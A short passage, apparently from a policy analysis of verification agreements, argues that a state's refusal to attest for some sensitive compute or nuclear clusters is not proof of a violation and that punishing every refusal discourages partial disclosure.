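The agreement lets A withhold those clusters, so its first refusal of attestation breaks no rule, though a more hostile official might announce that it does. As calculated earlier, most of the parties that refuse a request can be innocent if refusing is common among honest ones. If refusal were enough to prove a violation, the 11 small states about which the nuclear agency draws no conclusion would all be violators, and Grenada would have been one until it signed a new form in 2025.

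Treating every refusal as a breach also gives A a reason to share less. A revealed something about ten of the 15 sensitive clusters by providing attestations, when it could have refused for all 15. If B condemns A as strongly for five refusals as it would have for 15, A gains nothing from those ten attestations and may not offer them next year.
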